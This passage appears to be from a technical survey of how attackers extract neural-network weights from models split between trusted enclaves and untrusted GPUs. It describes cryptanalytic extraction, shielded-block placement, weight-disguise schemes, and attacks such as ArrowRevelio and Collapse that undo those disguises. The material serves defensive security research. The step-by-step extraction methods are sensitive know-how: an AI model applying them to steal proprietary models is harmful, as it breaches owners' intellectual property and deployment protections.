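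Otherwise, a passive attacker has to train a copy of the block to turn each recorded x into the recorded y. In principle, the records contain enough information to do this. A small transformer's feed-forward block with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs has about 4.7 million weights and biases. Each token gives 768 equations, so 6,149 tokens give as many equations as unknowns. But the equations multiply unknowns together, and training may not find the right solution. The attacker is still better off than in the whole-model baseline, where a query produces one label rather than hundreds of numbers.

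An active attacker can create the conditions of the worked example. Li and colleagues include an attacker who controls the operating system in their threat model. The accelerator's results reach the enclave through ordinary memory, so this attacker can overwrite them and send the block any x. The attacker can then move x along a line until the slope of y changes, and measure the Jacobian on each side.

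This takes many evaluations. Abad and colleagues tested their basic method on a network with 784 inputs. Once it had found the switching point, the method used 1,570 queries per neuron, 785 for each of the two Jacobians. A firm limit of 500 queries would stop the attack before it recovered one neuron. In a transformer's feed-forward block, however, an attacker who can overwrite every token's vector gets one evaluation per token, so a single text of 1,570 tokens could be enough for one neuron.

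If the enclave checks the accelerator's results before using them, it will reject the false vectors and stop this attack. Checking doesn't stop the passive attacker, whose accelerator returns only correct results. The attacker can also still choose the network's inputs. If the block is at the start of the network, those inputs go straight into it before the accelerator has computed anything for the enclave to check. If the block comes later, the attacker can look for an image that the preceding layers turn into something close to the desired x. Pixel values usually come in steps of 1/255, which makes fine adjustments difficult, and words can't change by small amounts.

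### From gradients to cryptanalysis

Researchers developed these methods for networks behind prediction services, where a customer chooses the inputs and sees the final outputs. Such a network is mathematically equivalent to one large shielded block whose inputs and outputs are visible.

Abad and colleagues trace the approach to Milli and colleagues (2019), who used the gradients that some services publish to explain their predictions. A gradient is a row of the Jacobian, so the attacker gets that row directly instead of estimating it from several queries. Jagielski and colleagues then used ordinary outputs, but could extract only a few layers.

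Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the problem as cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers, because a network, like many ciphers, alternates linear steps with simple nonlinear ones. Their attack was about a million times more precise than the one by Jagielski and colleagues and used 100 times fewer queries. They extracted a 100,000-parameter classifier of MNIST handwritten digits with about three million queries and less than an hour of computation.

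The attacker recovers the network one layer at a time. A neuron in the first hidden layer gives the same row r, up to scale, at every input where it switches. A deeper neuron's row varies with which earlier neurons are on. The attacker therefore collects the rows that recur, reconstructs the first layer from them, calculates its outputs and repeats the process on the second layer.

Each switching point of a deeper neuron usually reveals only some of the neuron's weights, because neurons that are off in the previous layer contribute nothing. Suppose one switching point reveals the first, second and fourth weights, and another reveals the first, second, third and fifth. If the ratio of the first weight to the second is the same in both sets, they probably belong to the same neuron, and the attacker can rescale and merge them.

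The 2020 attack found the signs by trial, which took time exponential in the number of neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) found a polynomial-time method and used it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters, but they assumed that the attacker already knew the size of every weight. Foerster and colleagues later showed that recovering those sizes was the bottleneck, and that the existing method for doing so failed beyond the third layer.

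In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues identified two reasons for this. In deeper layers, the switching points often gave too few independent equations, and the attack misidentified neurons from later layers as neurons in the target layer. They fixed the first problem by combining equations from more switching points and the second by filtering out the false matches. The third-layer limit came from flaws in the attack, so it gave model owners no lasting protection.

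### Present reach

Recent demonstrations cover deeper networks than the earlier ones, but with very few neurons.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Hidden layers | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Raw outputs | 8 layers of 8 neurons | 64-bit | Almost all weights; relative output error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space |
| Abad and colleagues | Raw outputs, using the whole vector | 1 layer of 8 or 32 neurons | 64-, 32- and 16-bit | Individual neurons: almost exact at 64 bits, small errors at 32, large errors at 16 |
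| Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) | Labels only | 4 or 6 layers of 16 neurons | High precision | Same label as the original on over 98% of random inputs |

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input and sees the raw outputs. They also assume that the network is fully connected, uses ReLU and runs in 64-bit arithmetic. An attacker on a shielded block always sees the raw outputs, because y crosses the boundary. An active attacker can also send any input, unless the enclave checks the inputs. The main difference from Liu and colleagues' setting is the arithmetic, because accelerators usually work in 32 or 16 bits.

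Abad and colleagues tested how precision affects an attack on single neurons that starts from a known switching point. They compared methods that use one output with their own, which combines the jump in all outputs. At 32 bits, their method reduced the angular error in the recovered row by a factor of 13 for random weights and 18 for trained ones, with no extra queries. With each neuron's weights scaled to length 1, the largest error in any weight or in the bias was typically 0.0028 for random weights and 0.0008 for trained ones. Their digit classifier had few outputs. A block in the middle of a network returns hundreds, which should help the attacker further.

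At 16 bits the attack mostly failed. The typical largest error rose to 0.13 for random weights and 0.22 for trained ones, and only 1–2% of attempts found a usable point where only one neuron switched. Rounding errors hide the change in slope unless the attacker takes larger steps, and larger steps tend to cross the switching points of other neurons. The recovered rows were still much better than guesses. For trained weights, their cosine similarity to the true rows was about 0.62, compared with about 0.03 for a random direction in 784 dimensions. Nobody has shown whether further training could turn such rough estimates into a good copy, so an owner can't rule it out.

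Labels carry much less information than raw outputs. An attacker who sees only labels has to follow the surface where the label changes and look for bends, which occur where a hidden neuron switches. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito and colleagues reconstructed trained networks this way without access to their internals, apparently for the first time. In a separate test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, their sign-finding step recovered 506 of 510 signs. Signs are therefore no longer the main obstacle at that width, though the full attack has only worked at width 16.

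Neurons that almost never switch are a serious obstacle to extracting deep networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) reports that in trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer, the lowest switching probability in a layer shrank exponentially with depth. An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, but one that is always on feeds the next layer, so leaving it out distorts every neuron recovered after it.

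They treat such neurons as linear and recover their combined effect from the next layer. In a test on networks of 64 to 256 neurons per layer, with up to 13 always-on neurons in the fourth layer, the recovered directions were off by an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The copy then matches the original as long as those neurons stay on. Because the test assumed that the attacker could find switching points without error, Ito and colleagues describe the attack as "entirely theoretical."

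An active attacker on a split network can more easily make rarely switching neurons switch in the block's first hidden layer, because they can send vectors far outside the normal range and any neuron with nonzero weights switches for some input. They may still be unable to make deeper neurons switch, because ReLU outputs are never negative, which limits the vectors that can reach later layers.

### GELU, attention and large convolutions

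Liu et al., Ito et al. and Abad et al. all study fully connected ReLU networks. Most networks worth shielding have other components, for which there is much less evidence.

GELU has no sharp corner, so the Jacobian changes gradually. But for inputs above 5 or below −5, GELU differs from ReLU by less than two millionths. An active attacker can scale x up until each neuron's transition is narrow compared with the distances between neurons' switching points, and the change in the Jacobian across it is again close to c rᵀ. Applying LayerNorm inside the enclave at the block's entry prevents this, because it rescales every vector to the same size. Many hidden neurons are then in transition at once, and the change in the Jacobian mixes their rows and columns. This argument comes from the formulas, and experiments could reveal ways around it. Asselineau and colleagues and Qi and colleagues have published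 attacks on networks with other activation functions, so GELU's smoothness is only weak evidence that the block is secure.

Attention multiplies intermediate values by each other, so a shielded attention layer isn't linear over small regions even when the same neurons stay on, and the rank-one jump doesn't apply to it. In the shuffling experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, hiding the products inside attention kept attackers from recovering the query and key weights, even though they could see many other intermediate values. This suggests that a fully shielded attention layer is harder to break than a shielded feed-forward block, but the evidence is limited to two small models.

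Size and precision are the obstacles to attacking convolutional networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* reports that the polynomial-time attacks don't apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks in its experiments, partly because some of their layers expand the input. It also mentions that Coqueret and colleagues (2026) have extended the approach beyond fully connected networks.

Other recent attacks remove further assumptions. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) targets max pooling, which the earlier attacks left out. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) do not require the attacker to know the network's architecture.

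### How many layers are enough

Two linear layers with ReLU between them are provably weak against an attacker who can choose the block's inputs and read its outputs precisely. Such an attacker can use algebra to recover every neuron that switches, and experiments confirm this for small layers at 64 and 32 bits. An enclave that checks the accelerator's results stops the attacker from choosing inputs, and 16-bit arithmetic removes most of the precision. Nobody has proved that such a block is either weak or safe against an attacker limited to recorded inputs.

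With three or more linear layers, the same attack works in principle, and Liu and colleagues extended it to eight hidden layers. Their largest test network had eight layers of 16 neurons, or 128 hidden neurons in total, while a single feed-forward block in a small transformer has 3,072. The attack is therefore untested on blocks of realistic width and depth, and whether they are secure is unknown. The worst-case networks of Jagielski and colleagues don't settle the question, because trained networks don't look like them.

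### Where to place a block's ends

The last layers are the best place for a block, because the enclave can then return just a label. A block in the middle has to pass on its full output vector. A block at the start has the same problem, and the attacker also chooses its input directly.

A shielded block should start and end where the vectors are narrow, with the wide layers inside. Narrow vectors mean less data to transfer, and each recorded input-output pair gives a passive attacker fewer equations. An expanding layer also makes the layer after it harder to recover. If 768 inputs feed 3,072 hidden neurons, the hidden values vary in at most 768 directions within one linear region, so one switching point gives at most 768 equations for the 3,072 weights of a neuron in the next hidden layer. Attackers can still recover the weights by combining many switching points, as Ito and colleagues confirmed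 in 2025 for a tiny network that expands from 4 inputs to 10 neurons, so the expansion only makes the attack more work. However, a narrow input makes each Jacobian easier to measure, which matters most in blocks with only one hidden layer.

Narrow layers inside the block have the opposite effect because they have fewer neurons to find and fewer on/off patterns. Liu and colleagues note that the one earlier report of extracting a fourth layer involved a layer much narrower than its input, where the usual difficulties didn't arise.

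If a block ends near a max-pooling step, the pooling should go inside the block. With 2×2 pooling, only a quarter as many numbers cross the boundary, and a passive attacker can't tell which position each number came from. An active attacker can usually get around this by making the value at one position much larger than its neighbours, so that pooling always selects it. Pooling therefore makes an attack harder, but it is not a safe substitute for shielding another linear layer.

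Skip connections can undo the block's protection altogether. Suppose the accelerator supplies a second vector s that the enclave adds to the hidden values:

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁ + s) + b₂

An active attacker holds x fixed and raises one entry of s from a large negative value. The output stays constant until the corresponding hidden neuron switches on, which happens when that entry equals minus the neuron's hidden value. Repeating this for each entry reveals every hidden value, so W₁ becomes a single shielded layer with a visible input and output. The enclave can prevent this by accepting each vector only once. If s is the block's own input, the enclave should reuse the copy it already has. Otherwise, the block should start where the paths through the network have merged into one vector.

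A skip connection around the whole block can weaken the shielding, because the accelerator already has the block's input x and the block only adds a correction F(x) to it. An attacker who leaves the block out can still pass x to the next layer, and if the correction is small, the rest of the network may work reasonably well without it. Without a skip connection, the attacker would have to build a replacement for the block. In ResNets and transformers, where almost every layer has a skip connection, a block that covers several consecutive units still has this weakness, but the attacker loses more corrections at once.

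## Disguised linear layers with only activation functions in the enclave

Instead of shielding whole blocks, an owner can keep only the activation functions in the enclave and disguise the weights of the linear layers outside it. If attackers couldn't undo the disguise, the owner would get most of the split's speed without exposing the weights.

Papers on these disguises write a linear layer as XW. X has one row for each of the m tokens. Each column of W holds the weights of one output neuron, which formed a row in the earlier notation. The enclave can add the bias itself. The accelerator receives a disguised matrix W̃ and returns XW̃, which the enclave converts into XW.

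### The limit on the enclave's work

The simplest disguise adds a matrix R of independent random numbers to the weights W. The accelerator computes X(W + R) = XW + XR, and the enclave has to subtract XR. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is secure but pointless, because R is as large as W and has no structure to exploit, so computing XR takes as many multiplications as computing XW, the work being offloaded.

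Slalom's one-time pad avoids the problem because it masks the inputs. The weights are the same for every query, so the enclave can compute the pad's effect before a query arrives. A mask on the weights gets multiplied by the input X, which the enclave doesn't know in advance.

A usable disguise must therefore take much less computation to undo than the multiplication. Zhou and colleagues require this without setting a threshold, and they find that most published designs meet the requirement with four operations. The table shows the enclave's work for a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs and a text of 768 tokens, with the full random mask for comparison.

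| Operation | Accelerator receives | Enclave's work to recover XW | Multiplications or divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full random mask | W + R | Compute and subtract XR | 453 million |
| Sparse mask on 1% of the weights | W + S | Compute and subtract XS | 4.5 million |
| Low-rank mask, rank 2 | W + ABᵀ | Compute and subtract (XA)Bᵀ | 2.4 million |
| Scaling | WD | Divide each output column by its factor | 0.6 million |
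| Permutation | WΠ | Put the output columns back in order | none |

S is zero except for a few secret entries. A and B are tall, thin matrices with r columns each, where r is the rank. Their product changes every weight, but at rank 2 the enclave stores only 3,072 numbers for A and B in a layer with 589,824 weights. D scales each column of W by its own secret factor, and Π puts the columns in a secret order.

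### One formula for every combination

A designer can apply several of these operations in a row, but Zhou and colleagues prove that any such combination reduces to

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

where L is a low-rank mask. The proof uses a few identities. Two scalings in a row are one scaling, and two permutations are one permutation. Permuting and then scaling gives the same result as scaling with the factors in another order and then permuting, so all the scalings can move to the left.

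Masks can move too. For a scaling or permutation M,

(W + L)M = WM + LM

and LM has no higher rank than L. Likewise, SM has no more nonzero entries than S, because M only moves and rescales the columns. Adding two low-rank masks gives a mask whose rank is at most the sum of theirs, and the nonzero entries of sparse masks add up in the same way. Any chain of operations thus becomes WDΠ plus one low-rank and one sparse matrix. Taking DΠ out as a common factor gives the formula.

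Applying more operations therefore only increases the rank or the number of masked entries, and the limit on the enclave's work caps both. The disguise keeps the same form, so an attack that works on the whole formula works on every combination of the four operations.

| Design | What it does to the weights | Part of the formula | New disguise during use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | Multiplies each layer by a secret number | D | Yes |
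| TransLinkGuard | Reorders each layer, with a different order in the next | Π | No |
| TSQP | Learns a dissimilar version of a quantized network and rescales it | D | No |
| LoRO | Adds a dense mask built from low-rank factors | L | Yes |
| ArrowCloak | Scales each column, adds a multiple of one shared vector and reorders | L, D and Π | Yes |

SOTER also keeps some layers in the enclave. NNSplitter uses a sparse mask, changing about 0.002% of the weights and storing their true values in the enclave.

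ShadowNet only partly fits the formula. It scales and permutes the filters of each convolution, which corresponds to DΠ, but also adds a dense mask. Removing the mask entirely inside the enclave would take too much computation, so ShadowNet does part of the correction on the GPU. Zhou and colleagues note that this gives the attacker information about the mask, but they did not run their own attack on the design.

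### Inputs the disguise leaves exposed

Disguising W does not protect it if the intermediate values cross the enclave boundary in plaintext. An attacker can solve for W from those values, exactly as for a single shielded layer, without using the disguised weights W̃.

An activation-only split therefore also has to hide its intermediate values, for instance with one-time pads. The attacks below don't need to record these values because they start from the disguised weights in the accelerator's memory.

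### Directions that survive scaling and reordering

Disguised weights look safe if the attacker uses them as they are. Zhou and colleagues trained surrogate models starting from the disguised weights of five designs, across ten network-task pairs. Average accuracy was about 40% for every design, compared with 62.51% in the whole-model baseline, so an attacker who used the weights this way would do better to ignore the accelerator.

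However, fine-tuning a public network usually changes its weights only slightly, so each secret column points in nearly the same direction as the corresponding public one. Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction, and permuting the columns changes only their order. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this in ArrowMatch, an attack that compares the directions of disguised and public columns.

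For example, a public matrix might have columns (4, 3) and (−1, 2), which fine-tuning changes to the secret columns (4.1, 2.9) and (−1.1, 2.0). The enclave multiplies the first secret column by 0.5 and the second by 3, then swaps them. The attacker sees (−3.3, 6) and (2.05, 1.45) and computes the cosine similarity of each with the public columns, where 1 means the same direction.

| Column on the accelerator | Similarity to (4, 3) | Similarity to (−1, 2) |
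|---|---|---|
| (−3.3, 6) | 0.140 | 0.999 |
| (2.05, 1.45) | 1.000 | 0.151 |

The attacker can use the similarities to undo the swap, then shrink (−3.3, 6) to the length of (−1, 2). This gives (−1.08, 1.96), within about 2% of the true (−1.1, 2.0). In a real attack, the attacker corrects the remaining errors in length by training on a small set of labels from queries. Columns are easier to match in high dimensions, because unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular.

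Wang, Dong and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on four language models with seven datasets and five disguises. They recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy, and the surrogate models performed about as well as they would have with no protection.

Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LoRO*, also found a statistical weakness in earlier disguises and used knowledge of the public network to attack them. They fixed this weakness with the dense low-rank mask, which changes every weight. In their own tests, relative stealing accuracy was 0.94× against LoRO and at least 3.37× against earlier designs.

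### ArrowCloak and its hardness argument

Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak as a defence against their own attack. The enclave picks a secret vector v, multiplies each secret column by a random factor and then adds a random multiple of v to it:

w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Finally, it reorders the columns. The added vector changes each column's direction, but the enclave can still recover XW with little computation by calculating one extra product, Xv, and rescaling it for each column. In their tests, ArrowCloak defended against ArrowMatch 6.5 times better than the best earlier design.

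They also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding secret numbers from many linear equations that contain small errors and use arithmetic modulo a fixed number. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard and build encryption on it. ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a similar form, with the disguised weights as the known coefficients, the secret transformation as the unknown and the changes from fine-tuning as the errors.

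*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* rejects this argument. To inherit LWE's hardness, ArrowCloak needs a proof that anyone who can break it can also solve LWE, and rewriting its equations to look like LWE doesn't provide one. The arithmetic also fails because ArrowCloak multiplies every matrix by the same large number before rounding, so one side of the equation carries that number twice and the other side once. Finally, LWE requires random coefficients and independent errors, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the secret weights.

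Chiang, Zingg and colleagues had published a related objection in July 2026, in an appendix to their paper on MOSAIC, another masking system. If independent random noise replaces the changes from fine-tuning, the result can be distinguished from real ArrowCloak output, so the proof can't treat the two as interchangeable. Neither objection shows how to recover the weights, so ArrowCloak could still be hard to break even if its proof is faulty.

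### Removing a shared mask

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* also presents a practical attack, ArrowRevelio. The disguise adds a different multiple of the same vector v to each column of the weights. Across hundreds of columns, these additions reinforce one another along v, while the weights themselves point in many directions.

The attacker first subtracts the average column and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the matrix varies most. The strongest direction closely approximates v's. The attacker then removes this direction from both the public and the disguised columns, which eliminates one of the 768 dimensions, and the remaining parts of matching columns again point the same way. An assignment algorithm pairs each disguised column with one public column to maximize the total similarity.

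For each pair, the attacker estimates pᵢ and the amount of v by least squares, then subtracts the mask and divides by pᵢ. The attacker uses the public column only to fit these two numbers. The recovered weights come from the disguised column, so they keep the owner's private changes.

The argument that the mask stands out depends on the size of v. If v is a sum of many weight columns that don't cancel, the mask's contribution grows with the square of the number of columns, while the disturbance from the weights grows more slowly. In the BERT, GPT-2 and vision networks tested, this disturbance was always less than 0.06% of the mask's strength, and the estimated direction was off by at most 0.032°. A weaker mask would be harder to find, but it would also change the columns' directions less and so protect less against ArrowMatch. The researchers did not test masks of intermediate strength.

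ArrowRevelio uses no queries and no training data. On BERT, it took under 12 seconds on a machine with one GPU.

| Network and task | Columns matched | Owner's network | Recovered copy | Same output as the owner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 images | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, SST-2 film reviews | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 film reviews | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
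| ViT, Kvasir-SEG medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The first three rows give classification accuracy, and the last gives the Dice score, which measures how well the network outlines growths in medical images.

Results for two image generators based on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were less complete. The attacker matched all the columns, but the copies' images scored only 0.61 and 0.85 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Small weight errors may add up over the many steps each network takes to produce an image.

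The researchers also checked whether meeting the conditions in the LWE argument would have helped. ArrowCloak's designers had argued that the changes from fine-tuning follow a bell curve. This was true for all 73 protected layers of BERT, but for only one of 48 in the CIFAR-100 network and none in the image generators. Meeting the condition did not help, since the attacker copied BERT more faithfully than any other network. The researchers also matched 99.9% of the columns in an artificial victim network they built with bell-curve changes.

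### Raising the rank of the mask

An obvious fix is to use many mask vectors instead of one. If the enclave mixes r secret vectors into the columns, the attacker has to remove r directions, which leaves less of each column to compare. The researchers tried this on BERT with film reviews, keeping the masked columns at a height of 768.

| Mask rank | Enclave's correction work, as a share of running every protected multiplication inside | Columns matched | Copy's agreement with the owner's network |
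|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.05% |

The attacker could still match nearly every column at rank 512, and an automatic test found the correct rank in every layer. But the weights became harder to recover, because the attacker can't separate a column's weights from the mask in the directions that the mask occupies. At rank 512, these directions make up two thirds of the space.

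Film reviews have only two labels, so 48.05% agreement is about what guessing would give. But at that point the enclave does as much arithmetic as if it ran all the protected layers itself. The middle rows offer little protection for the work they require. At rank 128, the enclave does a quarter of the work, and the copy still agrees with the original on nine reviews in ten. An attacker with some labelled data could also train the copy further, which ArrowRevelio doesn't do. The work shares are based on counts of arithmetic operations, and running times depend on the hardware.

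### Collapse and the whole family

Collapse (Zhou et al., September 2026) attacks the full formula (W + S + L)DΠ. ArrowRevelio uses a single disguised copy of each layer, but Collapse can combine the versions an attacker collects when a design changes its disguise during use. Each change gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same secret weights.

The attacker first has to match the columns of one version to those of another. To do this, the attacker puts k columns from each of two versions side by side in one matrix and computes its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. If both sets come from the same k secret columns, the rank is k + 2r, because each version's mask adds r directions. The rank rises by one for each column in the first set that has no match in the second. Scaling or reordering the columns doesn't change it.

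For example, with k = 32 and masks of rank 2, two matching sets have a combined rank of 36, and sets that share 31 columns have a combined rank of 37. The attacker starts with two random sets, which usually overlap a little if k is large enough. They then swap columns one at a time, keeping each swap that increases the overlap, until the sets match. To find which columns correspond, the attacker removes one column from each set and checks whether the sets still match, which happens only if the removed columns are the same. They match the remaining columns by adding a candidate pair and repeating the test.

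The second step removes the low-rank mask using four aligned versions. The masks of any two versions lie in the same 2r directions for every column, so the attacker identifies them by finding the directions that two separate groups of columns share. Removing these directions also removes part of the weights, but a second pair of versions has its masks in other directions, and the two pairs together determine the complete columns. By Zhou and colleagues' conditions, this takes 6r independent directions, so in a layer 768 numbers high the attack can remove masks up to rank 128.

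The attacker is left with (W + S)D, with its columns in an unknown order. It matches the columns to the public network by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and estimates their scale. Weights that differ unusually from the public ones were probably changed by the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. It then corrects the remaining errors by training on labelled data amounting to at most 1% of the original training set.

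In three runs on BERT with MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the attack aligned every column correctly and located 99.2% of the sparse-mask entries. The next table gives average accuracy over the ten pairings, which cover four networks of 86 million to 1.54 billion weights.

| Disguise | Surrogate from the disguised weights | Surrogate after Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter (S) | 39.61% | 90.54% |
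| LoRO (L) | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP (D) | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard (Π) | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak (L, D and Π) | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four operations together | 39.69% | 89.97% |

The surrogate's accuracy averaged 91.11% for the no-shield baseline and 62.51% for the whole-model baseline. In every pairing, it was within three percentage points of the no-shield baseline, so adding more of the four operations barely helped.

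Zhou and colleagues ran each combination with only one random seed and tested only classification tasks, not text generation. They also tested the weight transformations on their own rather than the complete systems. That last limit may matter for TSQP, which retrains the network before scaling it. If the retrained weights differ enough from the public ones, matching by direction could be harder than the table suggests.

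According to Zhou and colleagues, changing the disguise more often weakens the protection because the attacker gains more versions to compare. In their tests, the sparse mask stayed fixed and the other three operations changed. For designs that change all four, they describe an attack that repeats the rank test on small random sets of rows to avoid the masked entries, but they report no results for it. Keeping one disguise forever doesn't solve the problem either, since ArrowRevelio needs only one version of ArrowCloak.

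### Attacks that need a public ancestor

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio both need the public network that the owner fine-tuned to make the secret one, called the public ancestor here. A different network does not work, even if it has the same architecture. When the researchers attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2 using an independently trained GPT-2, ArrowRevelio matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%.

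An attacker can tell when the ancestor is wrong. After removing the mask, the researchers measured the gap between each disguised column's best and second-best matches in a candidate network. The gap averaged 0.805 for the true ancestor and 0.009 for the unrelated network. An attacker with a list of public models of the right size could therefore try each in turn.

Collapse needs the ancestor only in its last step. Without the ancestor, the attacker could still compare versions to align the columns and remove the low-rank mask, but wouldn't know the columns' true order or scale, or which weights belonged to the sparse mask. All of Zhou and colleagues' tests gave the attacker the ancestor, so they don't show how much the attack would recover without it.

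An owner who trains from scratch on private data therefore avoids these attacks in their published form, but has to do a full training run. Recovering W from intermediate values that cross the boundary in the clear does not require an ancestor model, so the owner still has to hide those values.

### Mixing columns and rows

All four operations keep each secret column separate, and Collapse depends on this. Zhou and colleagues propose two operations that mix them. The first replaces each column by a combination of two secret columns, using a matrix M whose inverse also has very few nonzero entries, so that the enclave can undo the mixing cheaply. The second mixes the rows as well. To keep the product correct, the enclave applies the opposite mixing to the inputs before they leave. With the masks included, the accelerator receives

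W̃ = M₁⁻¹ (W + L + S) M₂

and the mixed input XM₁. The mixing matrices M₁ and M₂ cancel out when the enclave multiplies the result by M₂⁻¹, apart from the masks, which it subtracts as before.

With this disguise, surrogate accuracy after Collapse averaged 62.23%, about the same as in the whole-model baseline, and the measured running time was close to ArrowCloak's. But on the film reviews, the surrogate of a 490-million-weight Qwen2.5 language model reached 66.94%, against 51.17% in the whole-model baseline. For the image network, starting from the disguised weights gave lower accuracy than starting from the public ones, 53.40% against 68.44%.

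Zhou and colleagues state that they do not claim universal security for this design. They used Collapse without adapting it to the new operations. ArrowCloak also looked strong when its designers tested it against ArrowMatch, the attack it was built to stop.

An adapted attack might exploit the structure that remains. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the enclave mixes columns in pairs, so each resulting pair spans the same plane as the two secret columns. With 768 columns, there are only 294,528 pairs of public columns to compare with. Row mixing and the masks would distort these planes, so this search wouldn't work directly, and nobody has shown an attack that gets past both.

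GroupCover, an earlier design, mixes larger groups of columns and hides more than the four lightweight operations do. But it chooses the groups by how close the weight vectors are, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker with the public ancestor may be able to guess the groups.

### Heavier masks

According to *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), existing disguises with security guarantees are slow because the enclave and the accelerator have to communicate often, and the fast ones are insecure. MOSAIC, by Chiang, Zingg and colleagues, is one of the designs with higher overhead. It masks the weights of a language model's linear operations, sends those operations to untrusted GPUs, and runs the rest on a trusted GPU.

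The only independent measurements of MOSAIC come from *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system. The tests ran MOSAIC's own code in its faster mode on one trusted and three untrusted Nvidia H200 GPUs, with three untrusted GPUs needed because the masked weights took up about 290 GB. The untrusted GPUs spent 479 milliseconds on each generated token, and the trusted GPU spent 43. MOSAIC also adds noise to the model's outputs, unlike the four low-compute operations, which the enclave can undo exactly apart from rounding.

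## Measured resistance by which layers are shielded

Instead of disguising weights, an owner can keep the most revealing ones off the accelerator and leave the rest in plain form. Designers disagree about which ones those are, so some shield the last layers and others shield the first layers, the largest weights or a random selection. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack against all these choices in a 2024 study, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, that is still the main systematic comparison.

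### Five groupings under the same attack

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 designs and set aside five that didn't fit their setting. They sorted the other ten into five groups by what the enclave holds and tested one design from each, using its designers' recommended settings. DarkneTZ keeps the last classification layer in the enclave, and Serdab keeps the first four layers there. Magnitude shields the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the ReLU layers. SOTER shields a random 20% of the layers and multiplies the weights of the others by a secret number. ShadowNet shields only the activation layers and disguises the convolutions that run outside the enclave.

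According to Li and colleagues, who published an extended version of the study, Serdab's designers wanted to hide a user's input from a server, and DarkneTZ's wanted to stop attackers from working out whose records were in the training data. A poor result against weight theft therefore doesn't mean either design failed at its original purpose.

The attacker has the same public network and small query budget as before, and copies whatever secret weights the accelerator holds into the matching layers of the public network. For ShadowNet, the attacker first has to undo the disguise on the weights, and this succeeded for 95% of them. The shielded parts keep their public weights. The attacker then trains this whole surrogate network on the labels from the queries.

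The victim models were three image networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), each fine-tuned on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, UTKFace and STL-10). Li and colleagues added ResNet34 and VGG19, which raised the number of cases from 12 to 20. The accuracies below are plain averages over the 12 original cases. The ratios are as published, with each surrogate's accuracy divided by the whole-model baseline before averaging.

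| What the enclave holds | Design | Average surrogate accuracy, 12 cases | Ratio to whole-model baseline, 12 cases | Ratio, 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No-shield baseline | 84.2% | 4.28× | 4.57× |
| Last classification layer | DarkneTZ | 78.3% | 3.92× | 4.27× |
| First four layers | Serdab | 78.8% | 4.03× | 4.10× |
| Largest 1% of weights, and ReLU | Magnitude | 76.0% | 3.91× | 3.85× |
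| Random 20% of layers | SOTER | 73.1% | 3.76× | 4.20× |
| ReLU only, with disguised weights outside | ShadowNet | 78.2% | 4.28× | 4.56× |
| Everything | Whole-model baseline | 24.3% | 1.00× | 1.00× |

An attacker who can read every weight has an advantage of about 60 percentage points over one who sees only labels. SOTER, the best of the five schemes in the original study, reduced that advantage by 11 points, and DarkneTZ reduced it by about six.

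The ranking of the five designs isn't stable. SOTER's lead disappears in the 20-case version, where Magnitude does best, largely because of ResNet34. Against Magnitude, the ResNet34 surrogate reached only 14.31% on CIFAR-10 and 45.87% on UTKFace, about the same as the whole-model baseline. On the other two datasets it reached 70.94% and 74.68%. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the attacker reached 89.92% with the same 1% of weights shielded. An owner could not predict from the design alone which of these results to expect.

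ShadowNet's published ratio of 4.28 is the same as with no shield, but its 12 published accuracies give about 3.98 when averaged the same way. The difference comes mainly from AlexNet on STL-10, where the surrogate reached 35.98%, against 76.55% without a shield. ShadowNet is among the weaker designs by either figure.

### How much of the network has to go inside

The recommended settings may shield too little, so Zhang and colleagues enlarged each shield until the surrogate's accuracy came within a set margin of the whole-model baseline, and recorded the share of computation done in the enclave at that point. For the designs that shield the last or first layers, they added consecutive layers from one end of the network, dividing AlexNet and VGG16 at convolutions and ResNet18 at residual units. For the designs that shield the largest weights or random layers, they raised the shielded fraction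 in steps from 0 to 100%. ShadowNet has no setting to vary.

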